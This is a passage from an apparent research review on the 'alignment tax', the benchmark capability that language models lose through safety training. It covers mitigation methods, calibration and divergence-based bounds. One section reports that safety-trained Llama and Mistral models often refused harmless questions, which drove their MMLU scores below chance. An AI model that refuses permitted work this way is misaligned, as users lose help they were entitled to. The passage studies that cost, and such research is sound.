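Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, measured the tax during training. They repeatedly sampled several answers from OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, and fine-tuned it on the one with the highest reward. As the reward rose, the model kept getting worse at translation and reading comprehension, while its common-sense reasoning first improved and then declined.

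They then compared ways of reducing the tax, including early stopping, penalties on changes to the weights and a KL penalty. Averaging the model's weights from before and after training gave a better trade-off than nearly all the others. A refined version averages different layers in different proportions. For Zephyr-7B, another open model, it raised both the win rate against GPT-4, from 8.1% to 9.3%, and the reading score, from 37.5 to 38.9. Some tax remained in their experiments, and they called for a theoretical lower bound to show how much of it is unavoidable.

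### Reasoning models

The largest recent figures come from models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, which other researchers had trained from an ordinary Qwen model using worked solutions. That training made the model much better at mathematics and science but also much more willing to answer harmful questions. A survey by Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, found that leading reasoning models are often at least as vulnerable as other models.

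Huang and colleagues fine-tuned s1.1-32B with five passes over 1,000 safety examples. They tried two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs every harmful question with a short, fixed thought and an immediate refusal, while SafeChain includes long reasoning before each safe answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on a mathematics competition (AIME 2024), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and a broader mathematics test (MATH-500). The last column gives the percentage of 1,000 harmful questions that the model answered harmfully.

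| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered the model's average score by 31 points, more than reasoning training had added. The model ended up worse than the original Qwen on all three tests. The safety training took ten minutes on eight GPUs.

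One possible explanation is that the model learned to reason briefly about everything because every safety example contained short reasoning. Much of the loss would then come from reasoning less, and the model might still have the knowledge. But short reasoning isn't always harmful. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that other researchers got a better trade-off from safety examples with shorter reasoning.

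The fit between the examples and the model may matter more. SafeChain's reasoning came from a large DeepSeek model. When Huang and colleagues trained a smaller model from the same family on it, the GPQA score fell by only 1.0 point, but harmful answers also fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. They suggest that examples resembling a model's own writing do less damage. This would agree with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that forgetting depends on how far training moves a model from its starting point.

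Training a third model, LIMO-32B, on SafeChain lowered its GPQA score by 8.1 points but did not reduce its rate of harmful answers, which rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

The smaller differences may be due to chance. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the fall from 40% to 30% amounts to three problems. The 1.0-point loss on GPQA is two questions out of 198. Chance cannot explain the loss of more than 40 points on the 500 problems of MATH-500 under DirectRefusal.

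### Refusals and answer formats

A before-and-after comparison of scores, such as the one in *SAVeR$^2$*, doesn't reveal whether the model has lost an ability or has stopped showing it.

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report an extreme case in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers), each paired with a safe response. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, fell from 54.5% to 9.3%. Mistral 7B's score fell from 56.8% to 6.3%.

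Forgetting cannot explain such scores, because MMLU questions have four options and a model that knew nothing would get about 25% by guessing. If Llama did at least as well as guessing whenever it chose an option, it answered at most 37% of the questions. Mou and colleagues read the outputs and found that the models often refused harmless requests. Llama's score on a set of programming problems fell only from 68.6 to 66.3, which also suggests that much of its ability survived.

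The scoring rule may have made the fall look worse. Mou and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it began with the correct letter, so a model that opened with a sentence of explanation got no credit. When they added 12,000 general examples to the safety data, Llama scored 63.4%, above the 54.5% it had scored before any safety training. The extra examples probably taught it to answer in the expected form, since they are too few to have taught it much about the 57 subjects tested.

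Sun and colleagues tested the same unmodified Llama model on MMLU with their own procedure and got 71.1%. The two teams' starting scores differ by nearly 17 points, which is more than most of the taxes either team reports, so subtracting one team's score after alignment from the other's score before it would be meaningless.

Refusing a harmless question is a loss to the user, but it calls for a different remedy from forgetting. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly before safety training. Afterwards it refuses 10% of all questions and is just as accurate on the rest, so its score falls to 72%. A developer who sees only the eight-point drop might add more mathematics to the training data, when the problem is that the model refuses too readily. Reporting the refusal rate separately from the accuracy on answered questions would show what caused the drop.

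### Preventing forgetting

Some of the tax is real forgetting. A model uses the same weights for everything, so an update that makes refusals more likely can also make it worse at arithmetic. Several recent methods restrict the update to avoid this.

Mou and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common technique that freezes the original weights and trains a correction to each weight matrix. The correction has far fewer free parameters than the matrix, so training can change the model in only a few directions.

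Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, choose the directions more deliberately. They first run 1,000 ordinary prompts through the model and record the inputs that reach each layer. Call these inputs K and the layer's weights W, so that the layer computes WK. During safety training they remove from each update Δ the part that acts on those inputs, which leaves ΔK = 0. Then

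(W + Δ)K = WK,

and the layer treats the ordinary prompts as it did before. In practice this holds only approximately, because the method ignores directions in which the recorded inputs hardly vary.

Sun and colleagues compute gradients on small sets of general examples to find the directions in which small changes to the weights alter the model's performance fastest. They then remove the part of each safety update that lies along those directions. In a model with only two weights, for example, general ability might depend only on the first. If safety training would change the weights by (3, 4), the method would change them by (0, 4) instead.

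The next table compares pairs of training methods that start from the same model. Niu and colleagues compared their null-space method with W-DOOR, an existing safety method. Sun and colleagues applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then DPO, with and without their projection. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, AlpacaEval compares a model's answers with those of another model, and IFEval checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions, such as a minimum length. The figures are percentages, and lower is better for unsafe or harmful answers.

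| Model and methods | Measure | Before | Costlier method | Cheaper method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B: full or low-rank fine-tuning | MMLU | 54.5 | 9.3 | 53.5 |
| | MATH-500 | 45.8 | 32.6 | 45.6 |
| | Unsafe answers (WildJailbreak) | 18.3 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B: W-DOOR or null-space | GSM8K | 81.7 | 57.9 | 82.0 |
| | AlpacaEval | 94.4 | 76.0 | 94.3 |
| | Harmful answers (HarmBench) | 13.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
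| Qwen 2.5 7B: SFT and DPO, without or with gradient projection | IFEval | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| | MMLU | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |
| | Safety score (StrongReject) | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: SFT and DPO, without or with gradient projection | IFEval | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| | MMLU | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 |
| | Safety score (StrongReject) | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 |

W-DOOR and the null-space method brought Qwen to the same rate of harmful answers on HarmBench, but W-DOOR lowered Qwen's GSM8K score by 24 points and the null-space method did not lower it. The 24-point loss was therefore not necessary to reach that level of safety. The comparison is reasonably fair, because the null-space method did better on four of the six other safety tests and W-DOOR did better on two.

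The capability lost in a training run is only an upper limit on the smallest loss possible at that level of safety, just as it is under a divergence budget. Only a proof could show that the remaining loss is unavoidable.

The argument requires equal safety, which the Llama results with gradient projection do not quite achieve. The projection recovered 14 points on IFEval, but safety scores fell from 99.9 to 94.5 on StrongReject and from 59.4 to 45.8 on WildChat. Some of the recovered capability may reflect weaker safety training. The Qwen results are more convincing on IFEval, although the projection made the loss on MMLU slightly larger.

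Sun and colleagues summarize their results as an average gain, which rises from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen with the projection. This average combines safety improvements with capability changes, so it does not measure the tax. They advise reading it together with the individual scores.

A model can also become less safe while paying an alignment tax. In experiments by Niu and colleagues, the SafeRLHF method lowered Llama 3 8B's GSM8K score from 75.4 to 51.7, while the model's rate of harmful answers on HarmBench rose from 7.5% to 41.3%. Without the HarmBench result, the 24-point fall would look like capability given up for safety.

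### How far to trust the mitigations

The evidence conflicts on whether low-rank training preserves a model's capabilities. Mou and colleagues found that it preserved almost all of them, even when they trained Llama on new groups of jailbreaks in three successive rounds. After the third round, Llama's rate of unsafe answers on WildJailbreak had fallen from 18.3% to 1.5%, and its MMLU score had dropped by less than a point. But Sun and colleagues found that low-rank training with SFT and DPO cut the same model's IFEval score to 16.8, compared with 43.3 after ordinary training.

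The two teams used different data and training procedures, which may explain why their results conflict. Mou and colleagues note that full fine-tuning causes severe forgetting if the learning rate, the size of each training step, is too high. Training only a small number of parameters therefore does not protect a model by itself.

The projection methods mainly protect the abilities that their general examples represent. Sun and colleagues tested this on Qwen trained with DPO. When they used only helpfulness examples, the score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, fell from 3.3 to 1.9. With only truthfulness examples, the SimpleQA score was 3.2, but the IFEval score fell from 64.3 to 61.7. Using both kinds kept both scores close to their starting values.

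A benchmark that resembles the protected examples may make a method look better than it is. Niu and colleagues drew some of their 1,000 ordinary prompts from the GSM8K dataset, which is also one of their benchmarks. Their results on a programming benchmark are better evidence that the protection carries over to other tasks. Llama scored 13.4 on that benchmark both before and after training.

Niu and colleagues also compared their method with a KL penalty. Reinforcement learning without a penalty made the models safe but damaged their general abilities. Adding a KL penalty towards the original model prevented most of the damage but lost much of the safety gain. The penalty applied to the training prompts, which were all about safety, so it pulled the model towards its original answers on the prompts where those answers needed to change.

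The null-space method dropped the penalty and still did well on both safety and capability, even though it moved the weights further than ordinary reinforcement learning did. A model can evidently change a lot without losing capability if its behavior on ordinary prompts stays the same. Divergence averaged over safety prompts does not measure whether that behavior has changed.

Reducing the alignment tax can lengthen training. Gradient projection lengthened one training run from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, and mixing in general data took over 4 hours. In Leike's terms, the developer trades a performance tax for a development tax.

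Researchers have proposed other methods for reasoning models. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* describes a method that, during safety training, freezes the weights that matter most for reasoning. *SAVeR$^2$* first teaches the model to reason about safety, then selects training prompts of moderate difficulty and applies reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check.

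### Losses that accuracy misses

A model can keep its accuracy and still become less useful. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) studied calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model is 70% confident, it is right about 70% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, so zero is ideal.

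In a comparison of the base and aligned versions of seven open models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, accuracy was slightly higher in three of the aligned models and slightly lower in four, but calibration was much worse in all seven. For Gemma 3 12B, accuracy fell from 42.4% to 39.8%, while calibration error rose from 0.02 to 0.53. On GPQA, the average confidence of the Gemma models rose from around 40% to over 90%, with no matching gain in accuracy.

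Accuracy depends only on which option a model ranks first. Training can therefore move the probabilities a long way from the base model's without changing the benchmark score. Temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's probabilities less extreme by a fixed rule, can reduce the resulting calibration error without retraining. But Hu and colleagues point out that it needs labeled examples for each task and does not improve accuracy.

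They proposed averaging the weights of the base and aligned models instead, much as Lin and colleagues had done. The table shows the results for Gemma 3 12B. ToxiGen tests whether a model avoids toxic content, and a higher score means a safer model.

| Weight on the aligned model | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Calibration error | IFEval | ToxiGen safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 42.4 | 0.02 | 19.4 | 43.2 |
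| 0.4 | 44.3 | 0.22 | 40.7 | 43.3 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.43 | 76.2 | 58.2 |
| 1 (aligned model) | 39.8 | 0.53 | 77.1 | 86.4 |

With a weight of 0.4, the averaged model is more accurate than either parent and much better calibrated than the aligned one, but it has lost almost all the safety that alignment added and much of its ability to follow instructions. Even with a weight of 0.9, about two thirds of the gain on ToxiGen is lost. Hu and colleagues describe such models as superior to the aligned model, which is true of their accuracy and calibration. The averaged models therefore do not show that alignment could have reached the same level of safety without losing accuracy. Hu and colleagues warn that anyone who uses the technique needs to test safety again.

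Mixing in general data can fail in the same way. When Sun and colleagues added it to DPO for Llama 3.1 8B, the IFEval score recovered from 41.2 to 64.5, close to the original 67.3. But the tax nearly disappeared because the extra data had undone the safety training. The StrongReject score was 57.3, barely above the model's 56.6 before any safety training.

### Why some taxes are zero or negative

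Alignment training usually teaches useful skills as well as restraint. The aligned Gemma 3 12B scored 55.8% on the hardest problems of a mathematics benchmark, compared with 16.3% for the base model, but its MMLU-Pro score was 2.5 points lower. Averaging the two results gives a large negative tax, though most of the mathematics gain probably has nothing to do with safety. The developer would have to train a second model without the safety data to measure how that data affected the scores.

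The measured tax also depends on the starting model. Mou et al., Niu et al. and Sun et al. all started with models that developers had already aligned. Before Niu et al. trained it further, Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to only 1.4% of the prompts in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Any capability that the earlier alignment had removed was already missing from the "before" score, so a near-zero tax in these studies means only that making a fairly safe model somewhat safer removed little further capability.

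Chance can also make a small tax look like a small gain. With the null-space method, Llama's GSM8K score rose from 75.4 to 76.4. Niu and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 1.2 points for these scores, roughly what chance alone would produce on a test of 1,319 questions, so the one-point rise is not evidence that safety training improved the model's mathematics.

Some benchmarks show little of the capability loss. After SFT and DPO without projection, Llama 3.1 8B lost 24 points on IFEval but only 2 on MMLU, so a developer who tested only MMLU would have concluded that the tax was small.

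Standard benchmarks also don't usually measure the capability that safety training is meant to withhold. They contain few requests for help with crimes, so a model can refuse all such requests without lowering its score. But if a developer removed hazardous knowledge altogether, scores would fall on tests such as MMLU and GPQA, which include biology and chemistry. Part of that fall would be intended, and the developer would have to report it separately from the accidental losses.

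Alignment had removed little hazardous knowledge from the models that Hu and colleagues tested on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make biological, chemical or cyber weapons. The base version of Gemma 3 12B scored 56.2% and the aligned version 56.4%. Qwen 2.5 7B's score fell only from 60.8% to 58.4%. A model may still recognize the right answer in a list even if it refuses to explain a dangerous procedure.

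None of the 2025 and 2026 experiments described here used a model with more than 32 billion parameters. Askell and colleagues found that the same prompt hurt small models and helped large ones, so the tax on the strongest current models could be quite different. The developers of those models could measure it by training a second version without the safety data, testing both versions in the same way, and counting refusals separately from wrong answers.

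## Do the bounds predict the measured tax?

The bounds predict the measured tax only loosely. The lower bounds on capability loss apply to a model that has to stay near a weak reference, whereas most measured alignment taxes come from models trained from a capable base. A capable base model has zero divergence from itself, so limiting divergence from it does not force any loss of capability. In this case, the same inequality gives an upper bound on the loss.

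### The largest possible loss near a capable base

Suppose the base model answers 80% of questions correctly, and the aligned model's KL divergence from it averages at most 0.05 nats per question. Marking each answer right or wrong cannot increase the divergence, so the aligned model's success rate a must satisfy

a ln(a/0.8) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/0.2) ≤ 0.05.

The useful solution here is the smallest a, whereas for a weak reference it was the largest. A success rate of 0.665 requires 0.0499 nats and 0.664 requires 0.0506, so the aligned model scores at least about 0.665 and the tax is at most 13.5 points. This bound holds even if the base model is better at some questions than others, because averaging success rates over questions cannot raise the binary KL divergence.

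Under a max-divergence limit of K nats, wrong answers can become at most e^K times as common. If 20% of answers were wrong to begin with, the score is therefore at least 1 − 0.2e^K.

| Limit (nats per answer) | Lowest score, KL | Largest tax, KL (points) | Lowest score, max-divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 0.790 | 1.0 | 0.800 |
| 0.01 | 0.742 | 5.8 | 0.798 |
| 0.05 | 0.665 | 13.5 | 0.790 |
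| 0.1 | 0.605 | 19.5 | 0.779 |
| 0.5 | 0.339 | 46.1 | 0.670 |
| 1 | 0.143 | 65.7 | 0.456 |
| 1.61 | 0 | 80.0 | 0 |

For a small KL budget K, the largest loss the bound allows is roughly √(0.32K), so halving that loss requires cutting the divergence to a quarter. Once the divergence exceeds ln 5, or 1.61 nats, the aligned model could get every question wrong. Long answers can reach that point even when the divergence per token is small. At 0.001 nats per token, a 500-token solution has a divergence of 0.5 nats, which allows a loss of 46 points. At 0.0033 nats per token, the same solution has a divergence of 1.65 nats, so the bound allows any loss.

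The inequality requires the divergence on the benchmark's questions, not on the training prompts. It also assumes that the model samples its answers, but many benchmarks use greedy decoding, where the model takes the most likely token at each step. Suppose the base model gives the right answer to a question with probability 0.51 and a wrong one with probability 0.49, and alignment swaps these probabilities. The KL divergence is 0.0008 nats and sampled accuracy falls by two percentage points, but greedy accuracy falls from 100% to zero.

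*SAVeR$^2$* derives another upper limit from the training steps. If no step harms reasoning to first order, the total increase in the reasoning loss (a training error, not a benchmark score) is at most L/2 times the sum of the squared step lengths. L measures how fast the gradient can change. Taking twice as many steps of half the length therefore halves the limit. A developer would need a value for L to calculate the limit, and L is hard to estimate for a large network.

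### Does divergence track forgetting?

A developer cannot measure divergence on every skill a model might lose. Shenfeld and colleagues propose measuring the KL divergence on the new task instead, averaged over the base model's answers. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, using supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with many settings. They then tested its old skills on six standard benchmarks. A quadratic curve in the KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

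The fit was closer, at 96%, for a small network that learned to sort handwritten digits into odd and even and was tested on how well it could still classify clothing. Averaging over the trained network's answers instead gave 93%, and total variation distance gave 80%. Changes in the weights or internal activations accounted for only 34% to 58%.

An experiment on the same small network provided better evidence than a correlation, because reducing the divergence reduced the forgetting. Several labelings of the digits solve the odd–even task perfectly, and Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which one required the least divergence. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, although supervised training on arbitrary correct labels had caused more.

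The evidence from other language models is weaker. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained models on one task and measured the average loss of accuracy on others. They compared reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the model's own correct answers, and SFT on a larger model's answers. Each cell in the table gives the KL divergence on the new task, followed by the loss on other tasks in percentage points. Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle.

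| Model and new task | SFT, own answers | SFT, larger model's answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Countdown | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1,254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, IFEval | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
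| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

Reinforcement learning had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting in every row. But in four of the six rows, the SFT model that diverged more forgot less. Divergence predicts forgetting even less well across tasks. Llama diverged by 70.6 on Countdown without losing anything, while Qwen diverged by 3.0 on MMLU and lost 14 points. Over all models, methods and tasks, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52.

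Chen and colleagues also removed the KL penalty from reinforcement learning and found little change in forgetting, except when they trained Llama models on IFEval. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar result for image tasks. Divergence could still matter, because reinforcement learning reweights answers the model already gives and so may stay close to the base model without a penalty, as it did in the experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues.

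A third replication was inconclusive. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, taught models new facts from invented news stories and biomedical documents. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, they correlated divergence on the new documents with forgetting on two benchmarks. The correlations were between 0.22 and 0.54 for the news stories, and between −0.55 and 0.39 for the biomedical documents. None is statistically significant at the 5% level, because each rests on only six data points and would need a magnitude above about 0.81.

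The skills a model had learned most recently were a better guide to what it forgot. Padmanabhan and colleagues compared how much each of seven skills had improved during the model's original post-training with how much it declined afterwards, and found correlations of 0.83, 0.98, 0.94 and 0.56 for the four models. Llama's instruction-following score, which post-training had raised from 16 to 85, fell by 17 points after the model learned the news stories, while its MMLU-Pro score fell by 3. The divergence on the new documents is a single number for each trained model, so it cannot predict which skills will decline.

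How well divergence predicts forgetting also depends on the training method. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) compared GRPO with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move towards the ones that score well. Old skills declined as divergence grew under evolution strategies, but stayed stable over a wide range of divergences under GRPO.

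Divergence on the new task is therefore a reasonable warning sign when one method moves a model much further than another, but it can't be used to calculate the tax. Also, these experiments trained models on new skills or facts rather than on refusing harmful requests.

### A steering bound beside measured accuracy

*Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) plots a derived bound beside measured accuracy. Steering adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations while the model is running. The vector points from examples of bad behavior toward examples of good behavior, and a strength r sets its length.

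They score alignment as B, the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one. If the vector separates the two kinds of answer cleanly in the last layer, then

B ≥ tanh(g r + arctanh B₀),

where B₀ is the score without steering and g depends on the model and the vector. Steering raises the log odds of an aligned answer in proportion to r, so the gain is roughly linear until B approaches its maximum of 1. With B₀ = −0.5 and g = 0.5, the guaranteed score is −0.05 at r = 1 and 0.42 at r = 2.

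For questions unrelated to the behavior, Wolf and colleagues assume that the vector disturbs the scores of right and wrong answers at random. The model exponentiates these scores to get probabilities. Equal random increases and decreases cancel to first order, but exponentiation magnifies the increases more than it shrinks the decreases. The combined weight of the wrong answers therefore grows with the square of r. If P₀ is the probability of a right answer without steering, the new probability is at most

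P₀ / [P₀ + (1 − P₀) s (1 + h² r²/2)],

where h measures the size of the disturbance and s, which is at most 1, measures how tight the bound is. With P₀ = 0.80, h = 0.33 and s = 1, the loss is 0.9 points at r = 1 and 3.3 points at r = 2. Weak steering is therefore a good bargain, because alignment improves in proportion to r while the loss starts out much smaller.

Wolf and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B away from harmful and racist answers, and its chat version towards them. Alignment scores followed the predicted S-shaped curve. The probability of right answers to MMLU questions peaked near r = 0 and fell on both sides, as did performance on programming problems. A strength of 2.5 was enough to turn the alignment score from negative to positive, with a moderate loss of accuracy.

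This supports the shape of the curves more than their size. Wolf and colleagues chose g and h to fit the results, and almost any smooth curve that peaks at zero is roughly parabolic near zero. They also estimated g and h from the model's internal activations, and got 0.1 to 0.4 for both. The fitted values were higher, at 0.5 to 3 for g and 0.33 to 0.66 for h. Since the loss depends on h², a developer who used 0.1 for h instead of 0.33 would underestimate the loss by a factor of about eleven.

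The helpfulness bound can also be too loose to imply any loss. Wolf and colleagues report that one of the factors in s is at most 0.5. If s is 0.45, the bound starts at 0.90 for a model whose true accuracy is 0.80, and with h = 0.33 it does not fall below 0.80 until r reaches about 4.7. So at r = 2.5, the bound is consistent with no loss. The theorem also holds for each question only with some probability, 80% if ten tokens account for most of the probability mass.

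Assuming that alignment disturbs the model at random helps explain why a measured tax can be far below the upper limit for a given divergence. Suppose a base model answers every question correctly with probability 0.80, and alignment raises the log odds of a correct answer by 0.79 on half the questions and lowers them by 0.79 on the other half. The probabilities become 0.90 and 0.64. The average KL divergence is 0.05 nats, and average accuracy falls by 2.9 points, while the upper limit at that divergence is 13.5 points. To reach that limit, the model would have to get worse on every question, which is unlikely unless safety training conflicts directly with the skill.

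### A geometric theory of the tax

*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) studies this kind of conflict by treating safety and capability as directions in the space of a model's internal activations. The activations at one layer form a list of d numbers. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction, v. Each capability has its own direction, c, in which a small change raises that capability fastest.

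Alignment moves the activations by a vector δ of length at most B. This limit stands in for a KL budget, because for small changes the KL divergence grows with the square of δ's length. The safety gain is the component of δ along v, and the capability change is the component along c.

Young defines the tax rate τ as the squared length of v's projection onto the space spanned by all the capability directions. With a single capability at an angle α to safety, τ is cos² α. The highest safety gain S for a given capability change C is then

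S = C cos α + sin α √(B² − C²).

Plotted against C, this is part of an ellipse. Every point on it is achievable within the model's assumptions.

If the angle is 120° and the budget is 1, moving straight towards safety gives a safety gain of 1 and a capability loss of 0.5. Moving in the best direction that leaves capability unchanged gives a safety gain of √(1 − τ), or 0.87. Giving up 13% of the safety gain therefore avoids the whole capability loss. Whenever the tax rate is below 1, a developer can gain some safety without losing capability, but a higher rate reduces how much.

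Squaring also removes the sign of the projection. At 60° the tax rate is again 0.25, but moving towards safety now raises capability by 0.5. Young describes an angle of zero as an unavoidable trade-off, yet by the paper's own definitions safety and capability then improve together. They conflict only when the angle is more than 90°, so using the theory for prediction requires the sign of the projection as well as τ.

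The theory also divides the tax rate into two parts. The first comes from real overlap between what safety and a capability require, and making the model larger does not remove it. Young suggests persuasive writing as an example, because the same skills serve manipulation. The second comes from accidental overlap, because a model has to fit many unrelated features into d dimensions. If m capabilities are unrelated to safety and their directions are random, this part averages m/d. With 40 such capabilities, it is about 1% at d = 4,096 and 0.5% at d = 8,192. This part does not shrink if the number of capabilities grows as fast as d.

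Young lists four predictions and does not test any of them:

- Measurements of the directions before alignment predict which tasks will suffer most.
- As models get wider, the tax rate falls towards zero for some tasks, such as arithmetic and translation, and levels off for others, such as persuasive writing and chemistry.
- Averaging the weights of two models in different proportions for each layer helps most when the angles differ between layers.
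- If a capability pulls two safety goals in opposite directions, holding it fixed makes the goals easier to reach together.

Young's paper connects the theory to earlier experiments, including Niu and colleagues' null-space method and Lin and colleagues' model averaging. Young says these connections were made after the fact and that any theory with an adjustable angle would fit the results equally well. At least one connection fits only part of the evidence. Young calculates that a rank-8 update to a model of width 4,096 should disturb a typical capability by about 0.2%, which agrees with the small losses that Mou and colleagues found. But Sun and colleagues found that low-rank safety training badly damaged Llama 3.1 8B's ability to follow instructions.

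*FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), a later set of stress tests for steering methods, bears on the theory but does not test it properly. It found that the difference in capability loss between two methods was consistent with how much each overlapped with capability directions. It describes such measurements as informative but not decisive, because some settings with favorable geometry still failed.

Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5-4B eight times on preferences about company filings and tested it on three tasks. Accuracy fell by 0.55 points for extracting details from a filing, 3.52 points for writing a structured command, and 30 points for choosing one of five labels. Yuan suggests that tasks suffer more when their answer format is unlike the long prose that the training mainly favored, and says this could be an instance of Young's theory. But Yuan measured no directions,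 and the training was unrelated to safety. Even a correct prediction of the order would be weak evidence, because a random guess puts three tasks in the right order one time in six.

### Why measured losses and limits differ

When the reference model is weak, the theoretical minimum capability loss can be zero even though the measured loss is large. In the Anchored Decoding experiments of He and colleagues, a budget of 20 nats per answer made biographies hardly more factual than the safe model's. If each biography makes ten independent claims, the binary KL inequality implies that raising the factuality score from the safe model's 0.09 to Llama's 0.52 takes about 0.6 nats per claim, or 6 nats in total. The 20-nat budget exceeds this, so the inequality doesn't require any loss of factuality relative to Llama.

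As with the programming problems in those experiments, much of the difference probably comes from wording, which also uses up budget. The inequality describes a method that makes only the changes that affect the score.

Training from a capable base model adds capability losses from inefficient algorithms, forgetting and needless refusals. The divergence limits do not make these losses necessary, so better training could reduce them.

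A measured tax can also look smaller than the theory allows. In the running example, the minimum loss with a budget of 1 nat is 24 points. But suppose the reference is as good as the capable model on 95% of a benchmark's questions, and the other 5% are like the running example. The minimum loss over the whole benchmark is then 1.2 points. The 24-point figure applies only to that 5%, because the budget restricts capability only where the two models need to differ.

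The benchmark may also miss part of the loss. Yuan's results show that probabilities can move a lot before greedy accuracy changes much. The average log-probability of the right answer fell by 1.04 nats per token on the structured commands and by 1.47 on the labels, but accuracy fell by 3.5 points on the first task and 30 on the second. Accuracy also doesn't measure variety. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) finds that aligned models sometimes give answers that all mean the same thing when asked a question repeatedly, which makes it harder to judge their uncertainty by comparing samples. This happened on 4.0% of questions for a model trained with one DPO recipe and 0.5% for a model trained with another.

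Scoring errors can make a tax appear where there is none. Partway through Yuan's training runs, accuracy on the extraction task was 61.6% under strict matching, but 98.8% when Yuan counted "Item 1" and "1" as the same answer.

### What a direct test would need

No published study appears to have both computed an information-theoretic limit and measured the loss of benchmark capability for the same model under the same constraint. Monteiro Paes and colleagues come closest, but their frontier describes reward, and they treat KL divergence as a proxy for retained capability. Wolf and colleagues measured capability, but their bound depends on steering strength rather than a divergence budget. Chen and colleagues report both divergence and lost accuracy, but on different prompts. Cao suggests that the limited capacity of human feedback could explain the alignment tax, but does not calculate how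 large a tax it would cause in any particular model.

The missing experiment would not be hard to run on open models. It has two parts because a capable base model and a weak reference require opposite comparisons.

For the first part, researchers could take base models of three sizes from one family and give each several amounts of safety training, using at least two methods. They would also give a control copy of each model the same amount of training on harmless data, to separate the effect of the safety examples from that of further training. They would then sample many answers from each model to each of about 1,000 benchmark questions.

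They would need to record, for every question:

- the success rates of the base and aligned models, with refusals counted separately, and the greedy score
- the KL divergence of the whole answer in both directions, found by adding up the exact divergence at each token
- the KL divergence of the final answer alone, which is all that the grade depends on
- the largest log ratio observed, as a rough guide to the max-divergence

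The upper limit could be much more useful if it were computed from the divergence of the final answer alone. On a multiple-choice question, two models may word their reasoning very differently yet have nearly the same probability of choosing each option. The divergence might then be 20 nats for the whole answers and 0.02 nats for the final choices. The inequality holds in both cases, but it limits the loss only when applied to the final choices.

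Researchers should run both models at the numerical precision the developer will use in deployment. Yuan found that the gap between preferred and rejected answers was up to 3.4 times as large with compressed weights as with uncompressed weights. Researchers should also decide in advance how small a loss they will treat as no loss, as Yuan did with a margin of five points, because failing to find a significant loss is not evidence that capability is intact. A score of 0.80 on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.3 points.

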